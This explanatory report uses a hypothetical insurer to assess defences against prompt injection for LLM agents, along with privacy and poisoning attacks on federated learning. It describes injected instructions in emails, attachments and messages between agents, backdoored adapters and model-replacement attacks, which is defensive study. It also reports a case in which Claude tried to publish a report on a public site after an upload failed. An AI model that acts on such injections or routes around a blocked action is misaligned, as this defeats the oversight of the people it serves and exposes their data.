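CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't rely on a model to recognise an injection. It develops a 2023 proposal by Willison to separate the model that chooses actions from the model that reads strangers' text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. In the insurer's case, the steps would be:

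1. A planning model receives the trusted request and a list of tools. It writes a short program for the whole task before any model reads the email.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model doesn't see the results.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter gives the email to a second model that has no tools. That model's answer becomes a value in the program.
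4. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the insurer's rules and allows or refuses the call.

For a query about a late payment, the program might be:

```
message = read_next_email()
number  = reader("Which claim number is given?", message)
claim   = look_up_claim(number, message.sender)
if claim.invoice_date is missing:
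    send_email(claim.registered_address, DATE_REQUEST)
```

If the email's attachment contains a request for the names of the clinic's other patients, the second model may follow it, but it can only return a strange claim number. The program has no line that looks up other patients, and the attachment cannot add one.

The records matter when an attacker tries to misuse a line that is already in the program. If the program computes a value $v$ from other values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, a cautious way to combine their records is

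$$\text{sources}(v) = \bigcup_i \text{sources}(v_i), \qquad \text{readers}(v) = \bigcap_i \text{readers}(v_i)$$

For example, the member, the clinic and the insurer's staff may read a claim, but only staff may read a fraud investigator's note about it. Only staff may therefore read a letter that draws on both, so the interpreter blocks any attempt to email it to the clinic. A second rule could block emails to any address that came from an outsider's text.

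### Fewer completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. An independent rerun found a much higher cost. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its origin checks on and off, alongside their own system, Randori. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

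| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks resisted, in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, origin checks off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, origin checks on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| Randori, origin checks on | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |

The fixed plan provided most of the protection. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for that task. The origin checks stopped the few remaining attacks but also blocked many legitimate tasks.

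The 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the 37.5% figure is wide, at about 27 percentage points either way. A second model showed a similar drop, from 34 completed runs to 18. Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with a version of itself, so their figures don't measure the full loss relative to an ordinary agent.

Randori completes more tasks partly because its plan can mark in advance a particular piece of outside data as trusted, which is called endorsement. Without endorsement, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% on one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% on another. Endorsement also allowed the only two successful attacks in 1,296 runs. In both, the task was to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

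Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's record-keeping. Suppose a program changes a value from "low" to "high" only if an account holds more than $10,000. Otherwise, CaMeL skips that line and never marks the value as secret, even though "low" reveals that the balance is $10,000 or less. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that it avoids this kind of error, as long as its developers label the data sources correctly.

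CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent included text from a database in its request to the next, which treated the whole request as trusted and followed an instruction hidden in the text. Their successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks in the benchmark therefore rarely exploited the flaw, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed somewhat fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

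These defences have larger drawbacks for agents that operate a screen, because a plan written in advance must allow for every window that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models when allowed five attempts at each task, and 28% on the first attempt. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A similar adaptation of FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time, used 29.6 times as many. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports only a modest loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo.

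### What the insurer's agent would refuse

With CaMeL and strict rules, the claims agent could still answer a clinic that asks about a late payment. It would refuse or fail at these requests:

- A clinic wants its payment letters to go to a new accountant. The accountant's address comes from the email, so the interpreter won't send anything there.
- A member wants her refund paid into a different bank account. The account number comes from the email too.
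- A patient asks the insurer to send her claim history to a new doctor, who isn't among the permitted readers.
- A hospital sends a spreadsheet of 30 claims with a different request beside each. The planning model can't write steps for requests it hasn't read.

A clerk could deal with most of these requests in a few minutes. But they resemble what a thief would ask for, and the agent can't tell from the email alone whether a request is genuine. The insurer could let members enter a new bank account number on the website after logging in, which would give the agent a trusted source for the number.

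CaMeL also depends on the task request coming from someone trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the first prompt among the gaps that matter to companies. Requests to the claims mailbox come from strangers, so the planning model has to work from the insurer's general instructions and would write much the same program for every email. The insurer might as well have a programmer write that program once, which would make the agent a workflow. If a clerk instead pastes a stranger's email into her own request, the planning model treats any injection in it as part of a trusted instruction.

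Even when CaMeL works as intended, it doesn't ensure that an answer is true. Text in an invoice could cause the second model to report the wrong treatment date, which the program would then include in a permitted letter to the right person. Foerster and colleagues showed a related problem, in which false information on a screen changes which of its legitimate branches a plan follows. If the insurer's program pays for emergency treatment at once and queues everything else, a fraudster only has to get the second model to classify the treatment as an emergency. The insurer still needs its ordinary fraud checks, such as comparing the invoice with the clinic's own records.

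Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. The insurer could require a clerk's approval before every payment, and the software would return any program that lacked this step to the planning model for correction. This avoids running a long task that would fail at the end, but CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs that contain loops.

### Simpler designs

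A company can get some of this protection without CaMeL's interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. CaMeL is an example of the fifth design.

| Pattern | How it works | Use in the insurer's agent | What an attacker can still do |
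|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Choose one of ten standard replies | Get the wrong reply sent |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Look up one claim and write a reply | Change what the reply says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Find the invoices among 50 attachments | Get a false yes or no |
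| Dual LLM | The acting model handles outside text only by a label, without reading it | Pass a summary of a letter to a clerk | Make the summary misleading |
| Code, then execute | The model writes the plan as a program | The late-payment program above | Supply false values |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the request before the model writes its answer | Turn a question into a claim search, then answer from the record | Trigger the wrong search |

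The action selector would suit much of the insurer's mail, because most queries about claims probably need one of a few answers. It is cheap to build, and an attacker gains little by controlling it. But it can't explain an unusual decision to a member, the kind of work that might justify using a language model.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

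The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as approving a false claim. The claims agent has all three of Meta's properties, so the insurer would have to remove one. It could accept mail only from known clinics, although a clinic can unknowingly forward a malicious attachment. It could take away access to claims, which would leave the agent little to do. Or it could limit the agent to writing drafts for a clerk to send. The rule counts properties within a session, which starts with a fresh context window, so an instruction planted in the agent's memory during one session could get around the rule by taking effect in a later one.

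### Human approval

Asking a person to approve each action works badly when there are many requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

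The study is limited because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and because Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most of those commands are probably safe. Other evidence also suggests that user review is unreliable. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts didn't make a command's effect clear.

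If a manipulated agent drafted ten harmful emails and the insurer's clerks did no better than the testers, about nine would go out. The insurer should therefore ask clerks for approval less often and give them more information each time. They should have to approve a message to a new address, but not a standard reply to a clinic's registered address. The approval screen should show whose records the message contains and that nobody has used the address before.

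People may also review plans more carefully than single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, though many of those rejections may be unrelated to safety. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, which makes an informed decision difficult.

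A refusal doesn't necessarily stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route when someone denies a request. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an upload of a report to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. When a clerk rejects a message, the insurer's software should end the task and give the email to a person.

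### Network limits and isolated machines

The insurer can run the agent on a separate machine that connects only to the mail server, the claims database and the model provider. An injected instruction to open an attacker's web address would then fail, regardless of the model's output. If the agent needs the web, Meta suggests letting it visit only addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones it constructed itself.

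Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Data can also leak through an approved site, as it did through the Microsoft Teams service in EchoLeak. The claims agent's most obvious way to leak data is email, which the insurer can't block without stopping the agent's work.

Another defence keeps private data off the agent's machine. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a trusted gateway stores each document and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. To send an invoice, the agent proposes a message containing the reference number. A separate program checks the exact request against the rules, fetches the document and sends it. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the approval is no longer valid.

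In Ma and Schmid's AgentDojo test, this defence cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%. In a separate test, it cut the rate of leaks through final answers, shared memory and messages between agents from 94.0% to 3.2%. Ma and Schmid used GPT-4o mini, a small older model, so a current model might have a smaller drop in completed tasks and would probably have a lower attack success rate without the defence.

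The summaries still reveal some information. The program that sends messages can enforce only the rules it has, so if those rules allow the agent to email any registered clinic, a manipulated agent can still send a member's invoice to the wrong one.

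## What federated updates reveal about private data

The privacy risk in the insurer's fraud model comes from training. A stranger can't hijack the model as he might the claims agent, because it doesn't read email or use tools. Each insurer sends the server only new weights, but it computes them from its claims, and the server can sometimes work backwards from the weights to the claims. Researchers call this gradient inversion.

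McMahan and colleagues were right that an update can't contain more information than the data behind it. It can still contain a complete claim.

### Recovering a claim by division

Feng and Tramèr's data traps recovered a training example by dividing a neuron's weight change by its bias change. The same division works on ordinary neurons, such as those in the first layer of the fraud model. Each one multiplies a claim's values $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds another trainable number, the bias $b$:

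$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Let $e$ be the error signal, meaning how fast the model's loss $\ell$ changes as $z$ changes. A weight affects $z$ in proportion to its input, while the bias affects it one for one, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = e\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = e, \qquad x = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial w}{\partial \ell / \partial b}$$

Suppose the error is 0.5 and the weight gradient is (1.5, −1.0, 2.0). The server can read the error directly from the bias gradient, because the two are equal. Dividing each number in the weight gradient by 0.5 gives (3, −2, 4), the exact values in the claim. If the first value is the number of claims the member filed that year, this reveals that the member filed three.

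The division also works if the client sends new weights after one plain training step, because the step size cancels. It requires only that the error isn't zero. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever $z$ is negative, and a claim that leaves such a neuron inactive has no effect on its gradient.

### What makes real updates harder to invert

Clients rarely train on one record at a time. If the batch also includes a second claim, (1, 2, 0), with the same error of 0.5, the summed weight gradient is (2, 0, 2) and the summed bias gradient is 1. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, 0, 2), which matches neither claim. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, this division returns an average of the records weighted by their errors.

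Running several training steps before sending an update mixes the records further. An insurer with 20,000 claims and batches of 64 takes 313 steps in a single pass, each from slightly different weights, and the server receives only the total change. Language models usually train with Adam, which bases each step partly on a running average of earlier gradients, so even one step can include traces of previous batches.

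Text is also difficult to recover because a small error in a word's vector can turn it into a different word, such as "benign" instead of "malignant", whereas a small error in a pixel hardly changes a picture. But an attacker recovering text has the advantage of being able to test every word in the model's vocabulary.

The test works because a layer's weight gradient is built from the vectors of the words in the batch. If the batch has 100 tokens and each vector has 2,000 numbers, the gradient spans at most 100 of 2,000 possible directions. The vectors of words in the batch lie within that span, and those of other words almost certainly don't. Once the batch has as many tokens as the vectors have numbers, the gradient can span the whole space, and the test then can't distinguish words in the batch from any others.

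### A server that only observes

The mildest attacker is a server that runs the training honestly but studies the updates it receives. An earlier attack, DAGER, applied a strict pass-or-fail test to each word, so a little noise in the gradient made it reject the real words. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead searched for the word vectors that came closest to fitting the gradient.

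One attack tried to reconstruct 16-token texts from the updates of Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model. Its score measures word overlap with the original, where 100 is a perfect match. Without noise, the attack scored 98.8 for a single text and 92.2 for a batch of eight. With a small amount of noise (a standard deviation of 0.00005), it still scored 95.9 for a single text but 39.7 for a batch of eight. DAGER, another attack, scored zero with any noise.

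*SOMP* by Li and Li (2026) addresses longer texts and larger batches. Their attack assembles candidate sentences from words that fit, computes each sentence's gradient, and picks the few sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed one. Against GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, it scored 88.4 on word overlap for a batch of eight film reviews of up to 512 tokens, compared with 69.3 for DAGER. For a batch of 16, Li and Li report 76.4 on a stricter score, which they label inconsistently. Against the much smaller GPT-2, the attack took only 11 to 22 minutes for a batch of 16 reviews on a consumer graphics card.

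Adapter updates can also reveal private text, even though they contain far fewer numbers than full-model updates. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered short texts perfectly from adapter gradients on Qwen2.5-7B, in batches of up to 128. On GPT2-Large, the attack was nearly perfect for batches of up to 32 but scored zero at 64 on two of three datasets.

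The paper attributes this failure partly to GPT-2 processing text in only one direction, but Qwen does too. The adapter's width is a more likely cause. These adapters pass each word vector through a narrower layer, and Chen and colleagues prove that the attack can recover at most as many distinct tokens as that layer has neurons. In the main tests the layer was half as wide as the model, which is wide for an adapter, and narrower adapters leaked less. The attack doesn't apply directly to LoRA, the method the insurer uses for its call-centre model.

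Membership inference can also be much more exact against federated updates than against finished models, where the tests compare losses. Chen and colleagues run a candidate text through the frozen part of the model and check whether the resulting vectors lie in the space spanned by the adapter's gradients. The check fails when the batch has too many tokens for the adapter, because texts that were not in the batch then pass too.

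### A server that alters the model

A dishonest server can choose weights that make the clients' updates easy to separate. Diana and colleagues did this to a small network that takes tables of numbers as input, so the network they attacked is the closest match to the insurers' fraud model.

In this attack, the server gives all 1,000 neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases. Every neuron therefore computes the same score for a record but responds only if the score exceeds its own threshold. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons, after rescaling, leaves only the records whose scores fall between their thresholds. If there is just one such record, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients returns it exactly. In the next round, the server moves its thresholds into the score ranges that still contain several records.

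An attacker can't tell by eye whether a record recovered from a table of numbers is real or a blend of two. The server therefore changes the last layer's weights, which changes every record's error, and splits each slice again in the next round. A slice with one record gives a vector pointing in the same direction as before, while a blend's direction changes because its records now contribute in different proportions.

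The attack recovered all 2,048 records in a client's census income data within 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth. The older attack it was compared with had recovered about 1,000 correct records after four rounds, mixed with about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't tell apart from the correct ones.

The researchers assume that clients never inspect the model. Insurers that did inspect it could catch this attack fairly easily, because 1,000 identical rows of weights in the first layer would stand out. Each insurer could also run a few hundred of its own claims through every new model before training it, since a model rebuilt for spying would probably score claims badly.

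Such a check might miss the attack in *From Efficiency to Leakage* by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), because the attack leaves the model's performance intact. The server hides a backdoor in an adapter next to the layer that turns words into vectors. It sets up the adapter so that each training text changes a separate neuron, and only once. This prevents large batches and the Adam optimiser from mixing the texts' updates together. The backdoor adds the same amount to every number in a word's vector, and the model's next normalisation step subtracts it.

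The researchers tested four language models, the largest of them Llama 3.2-3B, on four datasets. They recovered 59% to 79% of the training texts with nearly the same meaning, though not necessarily word for word. To set up the neurons, the server needed public text resembling the clients' data. Client texts that differ from this public text should be more likely to collide in one neuron.

### Another client

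The ten insurers might trust a neutral company to run the server, but they would still be sharing a model with competitors. Every client receives the model before and after each round, and it knows its own contribution. If $G$ is the average gradient of $c$ clients and $G_{\text{own}}$ is the attacker's, the average for everyone else is

$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

With two clients, $R$ is the other client's gradient. With ten, it mixes nine companies' data, and until recently this mixing prevented anyone from recovering exact text.

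Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, got around this by removing sentences one at a time. Their attack proposes sentences and accepts one only if at least three of its words match the blended gradient at about the same strength. It then subtracts that sentence's gradient from $R$, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats. Every sentence it accepted was genuine, and it recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly, from blends with up to four times as many tokens as there are numbers in each word vector.

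Nobody would see this attack, because the dishonest client follows the protocol and does all the extra computing on its own machines. The client can't tell from the combined updates which competitor a recovered sentence came from, although the sentence itself might name the company or the patient.

### Are the tested settings realistic?

Critics of this research argue that the attacks work only because the experiments use conditions that are unusually favorable to the attacker. These assumptions differ a lot between papers.

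| Attack | What a client sent | What else the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kalikman and colleagues | One gradient | The batch size and the length of every text |
| Li and Li | One gradient; in a separate test, the result of up to 20 passes | The client's update, unmixed with others |
| Chen and colleagues | Adapter gradients | The client's update, and a suitable type of adapter |
| Diana and colleagues | One gradient over all its records | Clients that accept altered weights |
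| Shi and colleagues | An adapter after several Adam steps, hidden in a sum | Control of the adapter, and similar public text |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | One gradient, averaged with the others | Full fine-tuning of one family of model designs |

The most common objection is that real clients take many training steps before sending an update. Li and Li tested this on GPT-2 with short film reviews, and the word-overlap score for the recovered text stayed between 93 and 100 across two to 20 passes. This is substantial evidence against the objection, but it comes from a small, old model. Recovery was also best when the training steps were few or tiny, which suggests that the total change still resembled a single gradient. A client that took more or larger steps might leak less.

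The backdoor from Shi and colleagues works with both adapters and Adam, so it better answers the objection that companies use them. It also works when the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. But it requires the server's operator to cheat, so it doesn't cover the risk that an honest operator might look at the incoming updates.

No result here shows an honest server recovering text from a current model after hundreds of local steps, with the client's update hidden among others. The insurers' fraud model is more exposed than the critics suggest, because it is small, it takes tabular data, and whoever runs the server may also set the training schedule. A dishonest operator could ask every client for one gradient over all its claims, the setting in which Diana and colleagues recovered everything.

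### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, which is all it needs. Suppose one insurer's update for a certain weight is 0.30 and another's is 0.50. The two insurers privately agree on a random number, 17.20. The first adds it to its update and sends 17.50, and the second subtracts it and sends −16.70. Neither message alone reveals an update to the server, but together they add up to 0.80, the correct total.

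With ten insurers, each of the 45 pairs agrees on its own random number, called a mask, for each weight in the model. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number, whatever the true value was. They also need a way to remove leftover masks if an insurer's connection fails partway through a round.

Masking prevents the server from studying individual updates, but their sum can still leak private data. If ten clients each send one gradient from a batch of eight, the sum amounts to a gradient from a batch of 80. Li and Li still recovered some meaningful text from batches of up to 128. Masking also doesn't protect against an attack by another client, since the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues uses only the average that everyone receives.

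A dishonest server could also send nine of the ten insurers a model whose neurons never respond. Their gradients would be zero, so the sum would be the tenth insurer's update. The insurers can prevent this by comparing checksums of the model before each round, but the comparison won't expose a backdoor that all of them receive, such as the one built by Shi and colleagues. If only one text in the whole group changes a certain neuron, the other nine insurers' updates for that neuron are zero, and the sum still reveals the change.

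The server could also invent clients. If it controls nine of ten participants, it can subtract their updates from the sum, leaving the real one's update. This risk is serious with anonymous phones but small with ten insurers who signed a contract. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of corruption.

### Differential privacy for a whole client

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the sum. The call-centre model's version of it protected one transcript at a time. Client-level differential privacy protects everything a client holds. With $K$ clients, the server clips each client's whole update $\Delta_k$ to length $C$ and adds noise to the sum, as DP-SGD does with the gradients of single examples:

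$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The total amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of clients, so the noise in the average shrinks as more clients take part. For a model with 10,000 weights and $\sigma = 1$, the noise in the average over 10,000 clients has a typical length of $0.01C$, while the average update can be as long as $C$. With ten clients, the noise has a length of about $10C$, which is at least ten times as long as the update it is meant to protect.

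Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known product that uses this method. Phones use federated learning to train the small language models that suggest the next word in Gboard. Google reported in 2023 that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a differential privacy guarantee, and that it would require one for every future launch. By early 2024 it had launched more than 30 of these models, in more than seven languages and 15 countries. Their $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$. These figures are more than two years old, and current models may have different values.

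The lowest value gives strong protection against any membership test, but at 13.69 the guarantee limits an attacker only if he keeps his false-alarm rate below about one in 880,000. The second model's formal protection is therefore weak, though that doesn't mean the model leaks private data.

Gboard's differential privacy guarantee covers the models Google releases, not the updates that reach its server. Google had combined differential privacy with secure aggregation in only two of the more than 20 models it described in 2023. For the others, users had to trust the company to add the noise and discard the individual updates.

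The same distinction weakens a defence test by Chen and colleagues, in which the server added the noise even though it was also the attacker. Their attack still recovered everything when there was very little noise, and enough noise to stop the attack made the model unusable. Setting the smallest 90% of the gradient's values to zero instead still let the attack succeed about 60% to 65% of the time.

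The results from Kalikman and colleagues leave more room for a compromise between privacy and accuracy. Gemma's accuracy after fine-tuning held up until the noise exceeded 0.01, but they tested the attack only with noise up to 0.001. At that level the attack scored 71.1 for one text and 19.4 for a batch of eight, so ten times as much noise might stop it with little loss of accuracy. They added the noise without limiting the length of each gradient, so the clients would have had no formal privacy guarantee even if the attack had failed.

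Ten insurers are too few for client-level privacy, but each has many members. Each insurer could train with differential privacy on its own machines, with all of one member's claims as the protected unit, and mask the result before sending it. The noise would then be added before anything reached the server or a competitor. This wouldn't hide facts about an insurer as a whole, such as a sharp rise in its claims for one drug, which might interest competitors more than any single patient.

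## How one participant can poison a federated model

Any of the ten insurers could corrupt the fraud model they train together. Suppose an engineer at one of them takes bribes from a clinic that bills for treatments it never gave. He wants the model to give that clinic's claims a low fraud score and to score all other claims as before. He would profit from the bribes while all ten insurers, including his employer, lost money.

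The server receives only a client's new weights, so it can't check how the client produced them. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, point out that federated learning software doesn't verify that a client trained correctly. A dishonest client controls its data, its training program and the weights it sends, and it can change all of them from round to round.

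### Poisoned data and falsified updates

The engineer could relabel the clinic's fraudulent claims as honest and let the training program run normally, which is data poisoning. Or he could ignore the program's result and send the server any weights he likes. Researchers call this model poisoning.

Data poisoning is weaker than falsifying the update directly, because the training program still computes the update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a calculation that outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no training record can make it 50, but a participant who falsifies the update can submit 50.

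Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared falsifying updates with poisoning data on a next-word prediction model with about 83,000 participants. An attacker who falsified updates needed to control only 0.01% of participants, or about eight, to make the model complete a chosen sentence with a word of the attacker's choice half the time. An attacker who poisoned data needed 2.5%, or about 2,100, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 400. In an image-recognition test, falsifying the updates of 1% of participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

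### Replacing the model in one round

Take a single weight in the fraud model, currently 2.0, and suppose the server counts every insurer equally. The model has almost finished learning, so nine insurers send back 2.0. The engineer wants the new value to be 3.0, so he needs a number $x$ for which

$$\frac{9 \times 2.0 + x}{10} = 3.0$$

He sends 12.0. In general, if $G$ is the current weight, $X$ is the value the attacker wants and $w_k$ is what each of the other clients sends, he must send

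$$x = G + K(X - G) - \sum_{\text{others}} (w_k - G)$$

With $K$ clients, the attacker multiplies the change he wants by $K$ and subtracts the other clients' changes. He can't see those changes, but late in training they roughly cancel out, so he can ignore them.

Doing this for every weight replaces the whole model with the attacker's own, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the attack model replacement. The attacker first trains his version on both ordinary and backdoor examples, so that it still does its normal job. If the server weights insurers by their number of claims, an insurer with 2% of the claims has to multiply its change by 50 and send 52.0.

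In the image test, one attacker participating in one round made the model label cars with a certain feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. The backdoor's success rate immediately reached almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on other images did not change. Poisoned data failed to plant a backdoor in a single round. Backdoors with unusual triggers tended to last longer, probably because training on the honest participants' data rarely changed the weights involved.

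*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as the other participants keep training. This fading matters less among ten insurers, because each takes part in every round, so an attacker among them can plant the backdoor again.

### Rules that replace the average

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no linear combination of updates, such as an average, tolerates even one client that can send arbitrary updates. Robust aggregation rules therefore limit the updates before averaging them or use something other than an average.

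Like differential privacy, a norm limit clips any change that is too long, but it adds no noise. With a limit of 2, the engineer's change of 10 shrinks to 2, so the server counts his 12.0 as 4.0 and the average is 2.2. He can repeat this each round, and the weight would reach 3.0 after five rounds if the other insurers' training didn't pull it back.

The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately. The median is the middle of the ten values, which is 2.0. The trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 2.0.

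Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. If the server expects at most $f$ dishonest clients, it gives each update $\Delta_i$ the score

$$S_i = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $C_i$ contains the $K - f - 2$ other updates closest to it. With ten insurers and $f = 1$, the score covers the seven closest. Each honest insurer scores 0 and the engineer scores 7 × 10², or 700, so Krum picks an honest update and the new weight is 2.0. A variant called Multi-Krum picks several updates in this way and averages them.

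The accuracy column comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues. It shows how well each rule worked without any attack, on an image task with 1,000 clients whose data differed.

| Rule | Result in the example | Dishonest clients tolerated among ten | Accuracy with uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | None | 86.6% |
| Norm limit | 2.2 | No established number | 86.6% |
| Median | 2.0 | Four | 84.2% |
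| Trimmed mean | 2.0 | As many as it drops at each end, at most four | 86.6% |
| Krum | 2.0 | Three | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.0 | Three | 86.2% |

Krum's limit comes from its requirement that $K \ge 2f + 3$, as stated in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018). Its accuracy is low because it discards all but one client's update in every round.

For the trimmed mean, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves an error that grows, apart from constants and logarithms, like

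$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the dishonest share of clients and $n$ is the number of records each client holds. If every insurer has 100,000 claims and one of the ten is dishonest, the first term is about 0.0003 and the second is 0.001. The attacker would then add less error than ordinary chance does. But this result assumes that every client's records come from the same population.

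### When honest insurers differ

The ten insurers don't have the same kinds of members. Suppose a new fraud involving dental implants reaches only one insurer. That insurer sends a change of 1.0 for a weight that helps detect the fraud, and the other nine send 0. The average moves by 0.1, so the model starts to learn about the fraud. The median and the trimmed mean don't move, and Krum rejects the update as an outlier. These rules treat a lone honest insurer the same as a lone attacker, although learning about frauds that only one insurer has seen is a main reason to form the consortium.

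An attacker can also exploit disagreement among honest clients. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction even though most clients are honest.

This is less of a problem with a norm limit, which only shortens an unusual update, but the insurers still have to choose the limit. A low limit weakens the update of an insurer that has made a real discovery, while a high one lets an attacker move the model further in each round.

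One remedy is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before applying a robust rule. According to *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), this makes most robust rules optimal in theory when clients' data differ. It wouldn't preserve the dental insurer's update, though, because the averaging would blend it with updates from insurers that haven't seen the fraud.

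### Attacks that stay within the rules

An attacker who knows the rule can send a less conspicuous value than 12.0. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attack called Little Is Enough, in which the attacker estimates the average and standard deviation of the honest values for each weight, then shifts the weight from that average by a small multiple of the standard deviation. If honest insurers average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, he might send 2.1. No single number looks odd, but he shifts thousands of weights at once.

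Bagdasaryan and colleagues build the evasion into the attacker's training. His model minimises

$$\lambda L_{\text{task}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ covers both the normal job and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ is high when the server's detector would find the update suspicious. This works only if the attacker knows or can guess what the detector measures.

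Krum can even help an attacker, because it adopts one client's update whole. If it chooses the attacker's update, he doesn't need to outweigh the other clients. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, one of ten clients was malicious, the same proportion as in the insurers' case. Krum chose that client's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the attack succeeded while the model kept performing well.

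### The conflict with secure aggregation

All of these rules require each client's update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In the example, masking lets the server compute only the sum of the ten values, 30.0. That sum is the same whether one insurer sent 12.0 or all ten sent 3.0. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can't detect the unusual update or trace it to a client. The insurers seem to have to choose between protecting their claims data from the server and protecting the model from each other.

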